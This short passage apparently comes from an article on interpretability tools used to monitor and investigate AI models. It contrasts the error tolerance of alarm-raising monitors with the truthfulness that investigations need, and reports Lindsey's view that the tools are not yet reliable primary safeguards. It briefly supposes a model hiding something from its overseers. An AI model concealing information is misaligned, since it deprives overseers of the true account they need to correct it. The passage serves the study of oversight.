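Descriptions must be more accurate for investigation than for monitoring. A monitor can be useful even if many of its sentences are wrong, as long as it raises the alarm in the right cases and people check them. An investigator who asks why a model hid something needs a true description, and a fluent but false answer would be worse than none. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
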